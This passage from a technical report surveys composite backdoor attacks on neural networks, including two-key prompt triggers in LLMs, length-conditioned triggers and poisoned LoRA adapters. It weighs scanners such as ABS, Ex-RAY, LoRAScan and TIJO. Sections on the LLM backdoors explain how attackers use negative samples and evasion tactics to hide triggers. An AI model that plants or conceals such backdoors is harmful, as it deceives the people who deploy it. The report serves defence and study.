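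A rough calculation shows that the signal weakens as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, the random partner of an airplane is an automobile one time in ten. If the backdoor works on 80.8% of those mixtures, it adds about 8 percentage points to "bird"'s share of all airplane mixtures. If the network otherwise names each half of a mixture equally often, "bird" would have a share of about 13%, and most other classes about 5%. With 1,283 people instead of ten classes, the same calculation gives about 0.11% for the target and 0.04% for anyone else, so the defender would need a huge number of mixtures to see the difference.

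Lin and colleagues tried the test on four clean and six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and found a threshold that separated the two groups. With the full validation set, it also detected every backdoored network from their experiments on missing training data and partial retraining, including one in which they had retrained only the last layer and the trigger worked just 22.5% of the time. The test can find a weak composite backdoor that ABS misses. But four clean networks are too few to estimate the false alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flags 40% of clean networks would still correctly clear all four about one time in eight.

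Detection also depends on the defender's choice of mixer. The backdoored networks had high scores when the defender's mixer matched the attacker's, but low scores when the defender cut the pictures diagonally instead. An attacker has no reason to reveal the mixer, so the defender would have to try several. Lin and colleagues consider this most important for small pictures, such as those in CIFAR-10, and for complex scenes, such as those in COCO. A spatial rule also makes detection harder, because pasting umbrellas beside people would not set off a backdoor that requires the umbrella to be overhead.

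### How the number of combinations grows

A defender could test every pair of classes separately instead of drawing pairs at random, so that other pairs would not dilute the signal. For n classes there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples:

| Task | Classes | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 10 | 45 | 120 |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 903 | 12,341 |
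| Faces | 1,283 | 822,403 | 351,166,081 |

The defender would need only a few pictures for each pair. Suppose the backdoor works on 80% of the mixtures of A and B, while 5% of the mixtures of any other pair get the label of some third class. The defender tests 20 mixtures per pair and raises an alarm if at least ten get the same unexpected label. This would find the backdoor more than 99.9% of the time, with about a 1% chance of any false alarm among all 822,403 pairs of faces. False alarms might be more common with real networks, since a mixture of two relatives could look like a third member of the family.

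The main drawback is computing time. Twenty mixtures for every pair of faces make about 16.4 million pictures, which would take 4.6 hours to process at 1,000 pictures per second. The same procedure for triples would take about 81 days. Lin and colleagues did not complete their own version on the face network because it needed more than 11 hours. A run that long is inconvenient for a research project but could be acceptable for a company about to install the network at its doors.

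The attacker can respond by adding people to the trigger. The face backdoor worked almost as well with four people in the trigger as with two, and there are about 112 billion ways to choose four people from 1,283. If the network requires all four, testing pairs would not find the backdoor.

### Natural triggers in clean networks

A scanner based on trigger inversion avoids this search through combinations, but it has to allow large patches to reconstruct a composite trigger. With large patches, it also finds many natural triggers, which are strong class features that act like triggers in clean networks.

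Some natural triggers are small. *EX-RAY*, the 2021 preprint that introduced the method of the same name, shows one in a clean ImageNet network. It is a 25 × 25 pixel patch with features of a junco, a small bird, including its eyes and beak. The network classifies 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos when the patch is added. The two birds look alike, so a small change is enough to make the network mistake one for the other.

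The US programme TrojAI ran a competition in which research teams had to tell backdoored networks from clean ones. In the second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean networks had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The planted patches in that round covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. When Ex-RAY's developers let ABS search for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it could flag more than 400 of the clean networks. A stricter size limit would reduce these false alarms but miss the larger planted triggers.

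*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 natural triggers of various kinds, found in a search of 56 normally trained networks that other people had trained and published online. Neural Cleanse found 24 and ABS found 53, all of them patches. In one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures to the target class.

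In Tao and colleagues' most extreme result, triggers covering half of the picture moved an average of 99.95% of test pictures to the target class on 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, and never less than 99.86%. They call these natural composite backdoors because the composite attack also joins halves of two pictures. The name is misleading, because their search optimises a single half-picture and places it on every input. If that half is full of bird features, a network that outputs "bird" is only recognising what is there. The result does not show that clean networks classify a combination of an airplane and an automobile as a bird.

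Tao and colleagues define a backdoor as a change that leaves the picture's class the same to a human viewer, and it is doubtful that replacing half of the picture does so. Their result is still a problem for scanners, because the same search also reconstructed a trigger from a network with a planted composite backdoor, and that trigger worked on up to 100% of pictures. A scanner that only measures how well a large trigger works would therefore find almost no difference between the poisoned network and the clean ones.

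Choosing another architecture does not remove natural triggers. Tao and colleagues constructed triggers on three CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on networks with different architectures, where most still worked more than 70% of the time. They conclude that the triggers come mainly from the training data, which all the networks shared.

### Ex-RAY: which features does the trigger use?

Ex-RAY analyzes why a reconstructed trigger works. A natural trigger for "bird" should work by adding features that distinguish birds from the original class, such as beaks and feathers, or by hiding features of the original class. A trigger made of car parts should not make a clean network classify an airplane as a bird.

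The method compares features inside the network, because reconstructed triggers usually look like noise to a person. Let g be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and h the rest. Take a picture v of the victim class V, which the trigger is supposed to change, and a picture t of the target class T. Ex-RAY looks for a mask M, with one value between 0 and 1 for each feature, that satisfies two conditions:

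h(M · g(t) + (1 − M) · g(v)) = T

h(M · g(v) + (1 − M) · g(t)) = V

Under the first condition, copying the selected features from t into v must make the network classify v as T. Under the second, copying those features from v into t must make it classify t as V. Ex-RAY looks for the mask with the smallest sum that meets both conditions, so that it contains only the features needed to meet them. In practice, the mask must work for a set of pictures from each class.

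Copying in both directions is necessary because a trigger can also work by hiding features. If a patch covers an airplane's wings, the network may classify the image as a bird even though the patch contains no bird features. A scanner that copies only toward the target can miss this, and would then mistake a natural trigger for a planted one.

Ex-RAY computes two masks. M1 separates ordinary pictures of V from ordinary pictures of T. M2 separates ordinary pictures of V from the same pictures with the reconstructed trigger. The trigger counts as natural if the masks overlap enough:

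Σ min(M1, M2) > β × min(Σ M1, Σ M2)

The default value of β is 0.8. In an invented example with six features, V is "airplane" and T is "bird":

| Feature | M1: airplane or bird | M2: trigger in a clean network | M2: trigger in a backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Headlights | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Metal surface | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Beak | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Feathers | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
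| Eyes | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Overlap with M1 | – | 2 | 0.2 |

The overlap has to exceed 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The clean network's trigger passes because it uses the features that normally separate birds from airplanes, but the backdoored network's trigger fails because it relies on parts of a car.

The search for masks is imprecise, so Ex-RAY has a second check. It swaps the two masks and tests whether the exchanges still change the network's answers as intended. If they do for more than 80% of the pictures, the trigger also counts as natural. Ex-RAY classifies a network as clean if all its reconstructed triggers are natural.

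### Direct tests on composite backdoors

The first test used five CIFAR-10 networks with composite backdoors and 20 clean ones. The researchers let ABS reconstruct triggers of up to 600 pixels, more than half of a 1,024-pixel image, and it flagged all 25 networks. Ex-RAY then cleared 16 of the clean networks and kept the alarms for all five backdoored ones, which left four false alarms and a combined accuracy of 84%.

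One of the reconstructed triggers had "bird" as its target but contained features of a car, such as wheels. So in that network at least, ABS could find part of the composite trigger once it was allowed a large patch. This suggests that the failed scans of 2020 missed the backdoor partly because of the trigger's size, and not only because the search could never reach the combination. Ex-RAY may also help because it considers triggers for one victim class at a time, so a search that starts from airplanes already has half of the trigger.

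Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, tested a later version on 100 networks with composite backdoors and 100 clean ones, divided equally among five datasets. ABS ran with the best size limit for telling the two groups apart, and Ex-RAY used triggers of up to half of the picture:

| Dataset | ABS: backdoors found (of 20) | ABS: false alarms (of 20) | With Ex-RAY: backdoors found (of 20) | With Ex-RAY: false alarms (of 20) |
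|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 16 | 12 | 18 | 3 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 12 | 9 | 19 | 6 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15 | 7 | 19 | 4 |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 16 | 13 | 17 | 3 |
| YouTube Face | 12 | 4 | 19 | 5 |
| Total | 71 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 92 of 100 | 21 of 100 |

This is the largest direct test in this report of a scanner on composite backdoors. Overall accuracy rose from 63% to 85.5%. With a generous size limit, ABS did flag 71 composite backdoors, but it also flagged 45 clean networks.

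Ex-RAY can also work with other scanners. In another test, on 20 backdoored and 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks, Neural Cleanse alone found seven composite backdoors and raised three false alarms. With Ex-RAY, it found 14 and raised four false alarms. Adding Ex-RAY to K-Arm, another trigger inversion scanner, increased the number of backdoors found from three to 16 and false alarms from one to six.

A false alarm rate of 21% is still high for routine use. Suppose someone scans 1,000 networks from a public repository, and ten of them have a composite backdoor. At the rates in the table, Ex-RAY would find about nine of the ten but also flag about 208 clean networks, so roughly one alarm in 24 would be genuine. A customer choosing between a few suppliers could reject any flagged network, but a repository could not remove a fifth of its collection on this evidence.

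The tests also lack independence. The first author of both Ex-RAY papers led the work on ABS and helped develop the composite attack. The team created the backdoored networks with the attack's published code, so the results may not extend to composite backdoors trained differently.

### How an attacker could evade Ex-RAY

Ex-RAY assumes that the trigger's features differ from those of the target class, and some of its failures come from exceptions to this. In one TrojAI network, the planted trigger was a red polygon, but a red border was also one of the features that separated the victim class from the target class, so Ex-RAY misclassified the trigger as natural. In a clean network with two nearly identical classes, it made the opposite error and misclassified a natural trigger as planted. Almost any small change moved pictures from one class to the other, so the reconstructed trigger did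 not need to resemble either.

Liu and colleagues tested an attacker who exploits the first kind of error by using part of a dog picture as the trigger for "dog". For each patch size, they trained ten backdoored networks:

| Patch size | Success of the patch on clean networks | Backdoored networks found |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 39% | 100% |
| 120 | 56% | 100% |
| 160 | 63% | 80% |
| 200 | 70% | 50% |

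The largest patch hid half of the backdoors. But it also made clean networks output "dog" 70% of the time, so the attacker gained little by planting a backdoor. A composite attacker might do better by choosing A and B so that their combined features resemble C's. In a face network, A and B might be relatives of C. Each person would still have their own label, so clean networks should not output C. This is an inference from how Ex-RAY works, and the published tests do not cover it.

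An attacker can also train the network so that triggered pictures produce the same internal activity as pictures of the target class. *EX-RAY* tested this with a patch backdoor. At moderate settings, the share of clean networks that the scanner flagged rose to 20%. At the strongest usable setting it reached 65%, while the backdoored network's accuracy fell from 89% to 82%. The scanner caught every backdoored network at these settings, but at the strongest one it also flagged most clean networks, so an alarm was weak evidence of a backdoor. The contrastive loss term in the original composite attack is a mild version of the same idea. EX-RAY's results on networks trained with the published code suggest that the standard attack is not enough to defeat the scanner.

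### Searching for features instead of pixels

Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed patch of pixels that works on every picture. Tao and colleagues loosen this assumption in two ways. Their search can let the patch and its position depend on the picture. It can also work on features instead of pixels. An encoder turns a picture into a list of features, a small adjustable layer changes them, and a decoder turns the changed list back into a picture. The search adjusts the layer to move most pictures to the target class without altering the features too much. This suits triggers such as colour filters, which affect every pixel slightly. For composite triggers, however, Tao and colleagues use the pixel version with a fixed half of the picture.

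Other scanners look for a trigger in the network's internal features. One method assumes that the features of all triggered inputs lie on a common hyperplane, meaning that they satisfy the same linear equation even when the inputs' pixels have nothing in common. This assumption fits a composite trigger better than the assumption of a fixed patch does. In the earlier toy model, combining any photograph of A with any photograph of B gives a = 1 and b = 1, so every such combination satisfies a + b = 2.

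The scanner might still miss the trigger, because ordinary pictures of C also share features and the search could settle on those, as Neural Cleanse's does. The scanner would then still have to distinguish a natural trigger from a planted one. Feature-space inversion does not require the trigger to be a fixed patch, but its success on warped or filtered pictures is not evidence that it can find a combination of two known classes.

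Some scanners don't reconstruct triggers. They train a classifier on many clean and backdoored networks, then apply it to the suspect network. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Liu and colleagues, one such scanner, Meta Neural Analysis, found 15 of 20 composite backdoors and wrongly flagged six of 20 clean networks. It did better than Neural Cleanse alone but worse than ABS with Ex-RAY, which found 17 backdoors and wrongly flagged three clean networks.

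Ex-RAY did well in the TrojAI competition, the best-known large test of scanners. On the second round's training set, ABS found 254 of 276 networks with patch backdoors but also flagged 218 of the 552 clean ones. Adding Ex-RAY cut the false alarms to 19, but the combination found only 198 of the backdoored networks. It also took first place on the organisers' secret test networks in two of the three later rounds. Those rounds used coloured polygons and photo filters as triggers, so the results show that Ex-RAY can screen out natural triggers but do not measure how well it finds composite ones.

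In their 2026 final report on TrojAI, Reese and colleagues cover trigger inversion and direct analysis of a network's weights, and they discuss how common natural triggers are. DeBackdoor, a 2025 scanner by Popovic and colleagues, needs only a model's outputs and searches through templates of possible triggers. Such a search can reconstruct a composite trigger only if its templates can represent one, and a patch template cannot.

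### Repairing a network

Training a large network is expensive, so a defender who finds a backdoor may prefer to repair the network rather than retrain it from scratch. In one method, unlearning, the defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on pictures of the victim class, keeps their true labels and continues training the network on them. The network should then learn to ignore the trigger.

*EX-RAY* reports a small comparison on five networks with planted backdoors and five clean ones with natural triggers. After unlearning, an attacker needed a larger patch to change the network's answers:

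| | Planted triggers | Natural triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Average trigger size before | 19 | 25.8 |
| Average trigger size after | 97 | 60.2 |
| Loss of clean accuracy | 1.0 point | 2.8 points |

The planted triggers were easier to weaken, probably because the network did not need them for its real task. The comparison did not include composite backdoors, which may behave differently because they use features the network does need. The researchers also warn that trigger size may be a poor measure of repair for backdoors based on real objects.

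Tao and colleagues tried model hardening, which generates new triggers throughout retraining and trains the network to resist them. In one CIFAR-10 network, hardening against patches reduced the success rate of natural patch triggers from 95% to 27%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Triggers that covered half of the picture still worked 100% of the time. This last result is weak evidence about planted composite backdoors, because replacing half of a picture with half of another can be expected to change the network's answer even without a planted backdoor.

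A more direct repair follows from how a composite backdoor is built. A defender who has identified A and B can mix their pictures and label each mixture as half A and half B, as CutMix does. Retraining on these samples contradicts the planted rule without changing how the network classifies either class alone. A defender who does not know the trigger could, in principle, mix random pairs instead. About one in 45 mixtures of different classes would contain the right pair with ten classes, but only one in 822,403 with 1,283 people. Lin and colleagues do not test this repair, and it would depend on choosing a suitable mixer, as their detection test does.

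### Filtering the training data

A trainer who receives data from other people can try to remove poisoned samples before they do any harm. *CBPF* (Xia, Hong and Wang, 2024), short for Composite Backdoor Poison Filtering, uses a composite effect to do this. The defender adds a harmless trigger to the data and adjusts the labels so that the network puts samples with only the defender's trigger in one class and samples that also contain the attacker's trigger in another. The defender can then use the network's outputs to separate the clean samples from the poisoned ones.

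For example, the attacker may have put a white square on some pictures. The defender adds a blue dot to all of them, without needing to know about the square in advance. The network learns to give one label to pictures with the dot alone and another to pictures with both the dot and the square, so the defender can identify the poisoned pictures by their labels.

A published summary of the method reports a filtering success rate of 99.91% and experiments on CIFAR-10 and a 12-class version of ImageNet. "Composite" in the method's name refers to the defender's technique, so this figure should not be read as a detection rate for the 2020 composite attack. Poisoned samples from that attack have two familiar objects and a false label, with no foreign mark for the defender's trigger to combine with.

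Filtering also does not protect against an attacker who trains the network, as in the attack of Lin and colleagues. Their training program creates new poisoned samples in every epoch, so the network can have a backdoor even if the original files are clean.

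## Triggers split across a prompt or across image and text

Researchers call three kinds of trigger "composite". The 2020 attack combines ordinary features that the network already recognises, such as two faces. Some attacks on language models require several artificial keys, such as one chosen word in each of two parts of a prompt. *A4O* stacks several faint effects on the same picture.

| | Ordinary features | Several keys | Stacked effects |
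|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Faces of A and B | One word in the instruction, another in the text | Slight warping, faint noise and sharpening |
| Are the parts classes the model already recognises? | Yes | No | No |
| Form of the trigger | Any photograph of A with any of B | Fixed words or marks | Fixed or computed effects |
| Training examples of an incomplete trigger | Ordinary pictures of A or B | The attacker adds them | The attacker adds them |

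All three designs follow the AND rule, so the false trigger rate matters as much for words and image effects as for faces. The explanation for the failed scans of 2020 does not apply here, because it assumed that the attack added no new feature to the network. A chosen word or a slight warp gets its role only through training, which may leave traces. A detector that catches these triggers may therefore still miss one made of two faces.

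### Stacked image effects

The attacker in *A4O* makes each effect weak enough to be hard to see and relies on the combination. On CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with the faint noise alone had an ASR of 10.6%, about chance level for ten classes. With all three effects, the ASR was 99.96%. The attacker also trains on pictures that have a single effect and their true label, to keep the network from relying on one effect. This only partly works, since one effect alone can still activate the backdoor.

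Neural Cleanse missed these backdoors on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a face dataset. STRIP found similar entropy for clean and triggered pictures. The paper also claims success against BTI-DBF, a defence that first isolates the network's benign features and then trains a generator to reconstruct the trigger. But its own figures for the basic version of the attack show the opposite:

| Dataset | ASR before | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after repair |
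|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.96% | 1.8% | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 99.8% | 9.0% | 79.5% | 76.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 0.2% | 58.9% | 16.1% |

BTI-DBF removed most of the backdoor on all three datasets. The damage to the network was acceptable on CelebA, but the repaired Tiny-ImageNet network was useless. A stronger version of the attack, which warps images with a trained generator, still had an attack success rate of 48% on CelebA after the same repair.

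### Two keys in one prompt

In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023, published at NAACL 2024), Huang, Zhao and colleagues place the keys in different parts of a prompt. Each prompt has an instruction, such as a request to name the emotion in a sentence, and an input, which is the sentence. The attacker picks one common word as the key for each part. As in the 2020 attack, the attacker controls the training and then offers the finished model to others.

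The training data have to cover four cases:

| Key in the instruction | Key in the input | Answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | correct |
| yes | no | correct |
| no | yes | correct |
| yes | yes | attacker's choice |

Huang and colleagues call samples with an incomplete trigger "negative samples". If each of n keys has a fixed place, there are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to include some but not all of them, or two for two keys and 14 for four. In text, however, a key can also appear in the wrong part of the prompt. With two keys, each can be absent, in the instruction, or in the input, which makes nine arrangements. One is an ordinary prompt with no keys and one is the full trigger, so seven remain in which the model should answer normally. By the same count, three keys and three parts leave 62.

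The team trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, with different sets of negative samples. The task was to sort short messages from a dataset called Emotion into six emotions, and the attacker's answer was "joy". The number of samples with the complete trigger was 10% of the training set in each case:

| Keys in the test prompt | No negative samples | Two negative sets | Five negative sets |
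|---|---|---|---|
| **Both in their own places (ASR)** | 100% | 99.97% | 99.9% |
| Instruction key alone, in the instruction | 1.9% | 2.4% | 1.4% |
| Instruction key alone, in the input | 2.1% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Input key alone, in the input | 99.96% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| Input key alone, in the instruction | 93.8% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Both in the instruction | 95.2% | 44.3% | 1.4% |
| Both in the input | 100% | 22.6% | 1.7% |
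| Both, with places swapped | 94.0% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Without negative samples, the model learned to answer "joy" whenever the input key appeared, wherever it was, with or without the instruction key. The two keys had always appeared together in training, so either was enough to predict the attacker's answer. The ASR of 100% did not show that the model was ignoring the instruction key.

Training on the two sets with a single key in its own place solved that problem, but the model still often responded when both keys were in the same part of the prompt. Adding three sets with both keys in the wrong places brought every false trigger rate below 2%. The model also correctly handled the two arrangements with a single misplaced key, although the team had not trained it on them.

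### The main result

The best-known result comes from the same model and dataset with fewer poisoned samples. When samples with the complete trigger made up 3% of the training set, the ASR was 100% and the false trigger rate was at most 2.06%. Clean accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 92.0% for a model without the backdoor.

The 3% counts only the samples with the complete trigger, which is 480 for a training set of 16,000 messages. There were another 2,400 negative samples, bringing the total to 18% of the original set. The false trigger rate of 2.06% is no higher than the ordinary error rate, since a model without the backdoor wrongly answered "joy" to 2.2% to 3.0% of the same kinds of prompt.

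Results at low poisoning rates were unstable. In the larger LLaMA-30B, the ASR was 96.5% at a rate of 3%, 50.3% at 5% and 100% at 10%. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models need more poisoned samples, but the evidence is weak because the ASR varied so much and the comparison covered only three model sizes on one dataset. At a rate of 10%, the ASR was close to 100% for all five of their main models, which date from 2021 to 2023. How many poisoned samples a current model would need is unknown.

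When choosing how many negative samples to use, the attacker has to balance false activations against ASR. Halving the number in one model raised the false trigger rate for the instruction key alone from 3.4% to 35.1%, while adding more tended to lower the ASR slightly. Huang and colleagues mainly tested two-part prompts and say that more parts would make it harder to prevent every false activation. They also say that their choice of negative samples may not be the best.

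### Checking the text and repairing the model

A defender can look for words that do not fit. The ONION filter removes a word if the text becomes much more predictable to a language model without it. It removed none of the instruction keys and only 12.1% of the input keys, because the keys were common words. Another filter, IMBERT, removes the words with the highest attention scores in the model. The ASR stayed above 95% after filtering.

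Splitting the keys helps them blend in only if the defender checks each part of the prompt separately. Perplexity is the usual measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. In a dataset of tweets, one key raised the perplexity of the instruction by 374, and two keys in the instruction raised it by 783. Over the whole prompt, split keys raised perplexity by 27, compared with 24 or 25 for two keys in the same part. A defender should therefore check the complete prompt, although keys made of common words may still go undetected.

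A defender can repair the model without finding the keys. In *Lethe*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a clean model on less than 10% of the original training samples and merge its weights with those of the suspect model. They also add short explanations of important words to each prompt, to draw the model's attention away from a possible trigger. They report that this lowers the ASR of advanced backdoors by up to 98%. They discuss the attack of Huang and colleagues as an example of a backdoor with several triggers, but the 98% is the best result across eight attacks and is not specific to split keys.

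### A key joined to a length condition

Part of a trigger can also be a property of the text as a whole. Most language models are transformers, which process the pieces of a text, called tokens, in parallel and therefore need a separate signal for their order. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses this signal to train backdoors that respond to prompt length. It also combines a length condition with a conventional key, so that the backdoor should activate only when the prompt starts with a certain string and has at least a certain number of tokens.

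Their training data cover the same four cases as the truth table above. When they used 300 samples for each case involving a key string or a long text, and 3,000 clean samples, the model began to respond to the string even in prompts too short to complete the trigger. Wen and colleagues corrected this by adding more examples of incomplete triggers close to the length threshold. The backdoor then stayed inactive in short prompts that contained the string.

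LLaMA-7B failed in the same way when trained without negative samples. When one part of a trigger is easier to learn than the other, the model tends to rely on that part, and the attacker has to add examples to prevent this. A carelessly trained composite backdoor may therefore respond to a single key, so it can still be worthwhile for a defender to test keys one at a time.

Wen and colleagues tried three defences, all on backdoors that respond to length alone:

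- ONION left the ASR at 90.5% even at its most aggressive setting. There was no suspicious word to remove, and the small drop came from shortening the text.
- BAIT, a scanner that looks for outputs a model is unusually ready to produce, did not flag any of the backdoored models.
- STRIP worked only on some inputs. Its text version mixes in unrelated text, which added about 60 tokens. With a threshold of 90 tokens, this pushed inputs of 65 to 70 tokens into the trigger range, and the average entropy fell to 0.01, compared with 0.79 in a clean model. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the values were 1.04 and 0.98, too close to be useful.

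The STRIP result suggests a test that deliberately varies prompt length. A defender can write prompts with the same meaning at many lengths and look for a sudden change in the model's answers, as Wen and colleagues also propose. This should work if length alone is the trigger. If the backdoor also needs a string, every test prompt would lack half of the trigger and the answers should stay normal. The defender would have to vary the length and search for the string at the same time.

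### LoRAScan: activation spikes in an adapter

Many people do not download a whole language model but a small add-on for one they already have. The usual kind is a LoRA adapter, which leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged and adds a correction:

y = W₀h + (α/r)BAh

Here h is the list of numbers entering one part of the network, A compresses it to a much shorter list of r numbers, B expands that shorter list, and α sets the strength of the correction. An adapter adds corrections like this at many places in the network.

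Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, describe an input-level detector for this situation, in which the defender trusts the original model but not the adapter. It measures the compressed lists that A produces. For each place in the network, let M be the largest response to any token of the prompt and ā the average response over all tokens. The score is

s = M × log(1 + M/ā)

The score is high when the response is both strong and concentrated on a few tokens. In an invented example, an ordinary prompt with M = 4 and ā = 1 scores 6.4, while a prompt with M = 10 and ā = 1 scores 24.0. If the response is strong throughout, with M = 10 and ā = 8, the score is only 8.1.

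Before using the adapter, the defender runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and keeps the 5% of places where the score varies least. LoRAScan then averages the standardised scores at those places for each new prompt. It rejects the prompt if the average exceeds the median for ordinary prompts by more than 4.45 times the median absolute deviation. Using all places instead of the most stable 5% lowered the detection rate from 98.5% to 81.2%.

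Obidov and Guo tested 75 adapters with five kinds of backdoor, including a composite trigger whose parts had to appear in a set order. The detector LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and accepted 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. ONION caught 72.1% of the triggered prompts.

The paper gives no separate detection rate for composite triggers, but its totals imply a lower limit. LoRAScan missed 188 prompts in total, and 2,495 prompts, one-fifth of those with triggers, had a composite trigger. Even if every missed prompt were a composite, LoRAScan would have caught about 92% of the composites. For any single adapter, the limit is about 75%, because the misses were concentrated in a few groups of adapters.

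These results are good evidence that splitting a trigger into several keys does not hide it from every input-level detector. A plausible reason is that the adapter has to respond strongly to the key words before it can combine them, and LoRAScan measures this response. If so, a prompt with only one key might also cause a spike, which would warn the defender earlier. Obidov and Guo report no test on incomplete triggers.

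LoRAScan takes about 30 milliseconds to check each prompt and 12 seconds to set up for each adapter. Because it rejects 3.4% of clean prompts, rare attacks would again be hard to find among the false alarms. The defender also needs access to the adapter's internal values, which a company that runs the model has but a customer who only sends it prompts does not. Obidov and Guo point out that an attacker could train an adapter to smooth out the spikes, but they do not test the detector against this.

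### One key in the image, one in the question

Models that answer questions about pictures take two inputs, so an attacker can put part of the trigger in each. The backdoor is meant to activate only when the picture contains a certain patch and the question contains a certain word. Huang and colleagues tested this design on two language models adapted to accept images. When 10% of the training examples contained the complete trigger, the attack success rate was above 92% and the false trigger rates were below 10%. The patch alone almost never activated the backdoor, but the word alone did so in more than 60% of cases at some lower poisoning rates.

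Huang and colleagues also adapted STRIP to these models. For each of 100 clean and 100 triggered inputs, they blended the picture with 100 other pictures, left the question unchanged and measured how often the most common answer appeared. At a false positive rate of 10%, STRIP caught fewer than 30% of the triggered inputs. They suggest that the question largely determines the answer, so the answers to clean inputs also stay the same when the picture changes. That is a general weakness of STRIP on such models. The test included no single-key backdoor, so it does not show how much the second key contributed to the failure.

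A model scanner that searches only one input cannot complete the trigger. Suppose the attacker's answer has the score 10(p + q) − 12, where p measures the evidence for the patch and q the evidence for the word, each from 0 to 1. The normal answer scores 5. A scanner that changes only pictures can raise p to 1, but while q stays at 0, the score cannot exceed −2. The same limit applies if it changes only the questions. A scanner that changes both can raise the score to 8, which is enough for the model to give the attacker's answer.

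### TIJO: searching both inputs at once

Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *TIJO*, carry out this joint search on models that choose from a fixed list of answers. For each possible answer, TIJO looks for a word t and a change f to the image features that together make the model give that answer to as many clean examples as possible:

choose t and f to minimise the average loss L(answer, model(question + t, image features + f))

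These models use a separate object detector, which picks out 36 regions of the picture and describes each with a list of features. The models process these features instead of the picture itself, so TIJO adds f to the features of all 36 regions and leaves the pixels unchanged. If the scanner pasted a random patch into the picture, the object detector might not select that region or might lose its details, and the search would get no useful signal.

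Words need another method because they can't be changed gradually. At each step, TIJO calculates how the loss would change if the numbers that represent the current word moved slightly. It uses this to estimate which word in the vocabulary would lower the loss most, and switches to that word. TIJO optimizes the word and the image features together over 15 steps.

TIJO tries every answer and keeps the lowest loss. A very low loss means that a particular word and image change, used together, reliably produce one answer, which suggests a backdoor. A simple classifier, trained on models known to be clean or backdoored, sets the loss threshold for flagging a model as backdoored.

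Sur and colleagues compared the joint search with searches of one input. The figures are AUC values, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Trigger in the model | Search text only | Search image only | Search both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word only | 0.98 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Plain patch only | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Patch optimised by the attacker only | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| **Word and patch together** | 0.46 | 0.67 | **0.92** |

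Each one-sided search worked almost perfectly when the whole trigger was in the input it searched, so a poor search method does not explain its failure on two keys. Neural Cleanse scored 0.50 on the two-key models. The joint search did nearly as well as the one-sided searches on single keys, so a defender does not need to know in advance which kind of trigger to expect. On two-key backdoors, the joint search scored higher when the patch was plain (0.97) than when it was optimised (0.86).

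Natural triggers are a problem here too, since some clean models reached a loss near zero, more often with certain architectures. A joint search has more freedom than a search of one input, so it can more easily find combinations that change a clean model's answers. When Sur and colleagues judged the models by how often the reconstructed trigger worked instead of by the lowest loss, the AUC for two keys fell to 0.53.

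TIJO also needs a collection of similar models, already labelled as clean or backdoored, to train its classifier. The researchers had hundreds, but a customer with one suspect model may have none. They left the question of attackers who know about TIJO to future work. Applying the method to a model that writes free text would require another change, because such a model has no short list of answers to try one by one.

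## What composite triggers mean for financial models

No published experiment appears to have backdoored a financial model with the kind of composite trigger that Lin and colleagues described in 2020. They used public research data for their face and news experiments. Other researchers have planted backdoors in models trained on loan, insurance and card data, but with different kinds of trigger. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on financial AI and distinguishes seventeen types, none of which is defined by a combination of ordinary features.

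How far the evidence reaches therefore depends on the use:

| Use | Closest experiment | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Face checks at account opening | Composite backdoor in a face verification network (2020) | No test in a bank's system, which may pass only one face to the network |
| News classification for trading | Composite backdoor in a four-topic news classifier (2020) | No test on a model that judges how news will affect prices |
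| Credit, fraud and insurance models | Backdoors triggered by values in a table | The triggers are field values, not features of classes |

### Face checks at account opening

A bank that opens accounts online often uses face verification to compare a customer's selfie with the photograph on an identity document. The 2020 attack reached an ASR of 80.1% on this task. If a dishonest supplier planted such a backdoor in the bank's network, a picture of person A and person B together could pass as person C.

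The bank's process may stop this attack before any backdoor detector runs. An account-opening system can crop the picture to the customer's face before passing it to the network, which removes half of the trigger. A bank can also reject any selfie in which the software finds more than one face. This is a minor inconvenience, since a customer with a bystander in the background can take another picture. Identity documents need a different rule because many carry a second, smaller portrait of the holder.

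The one-face rule fails if the software overlooks the second face. It also doesn't stop a trigger that fits on a single face, such as the sunglasses and smile that Ma and colleagues used together. The survey by Zeng and colleagues describes a 2025 experiment in which adding small patterns to face pictures gave an ASR close to 100%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. They argue that the method would carry over to face payment and account login, but the experiment used an ordinary face classifier.

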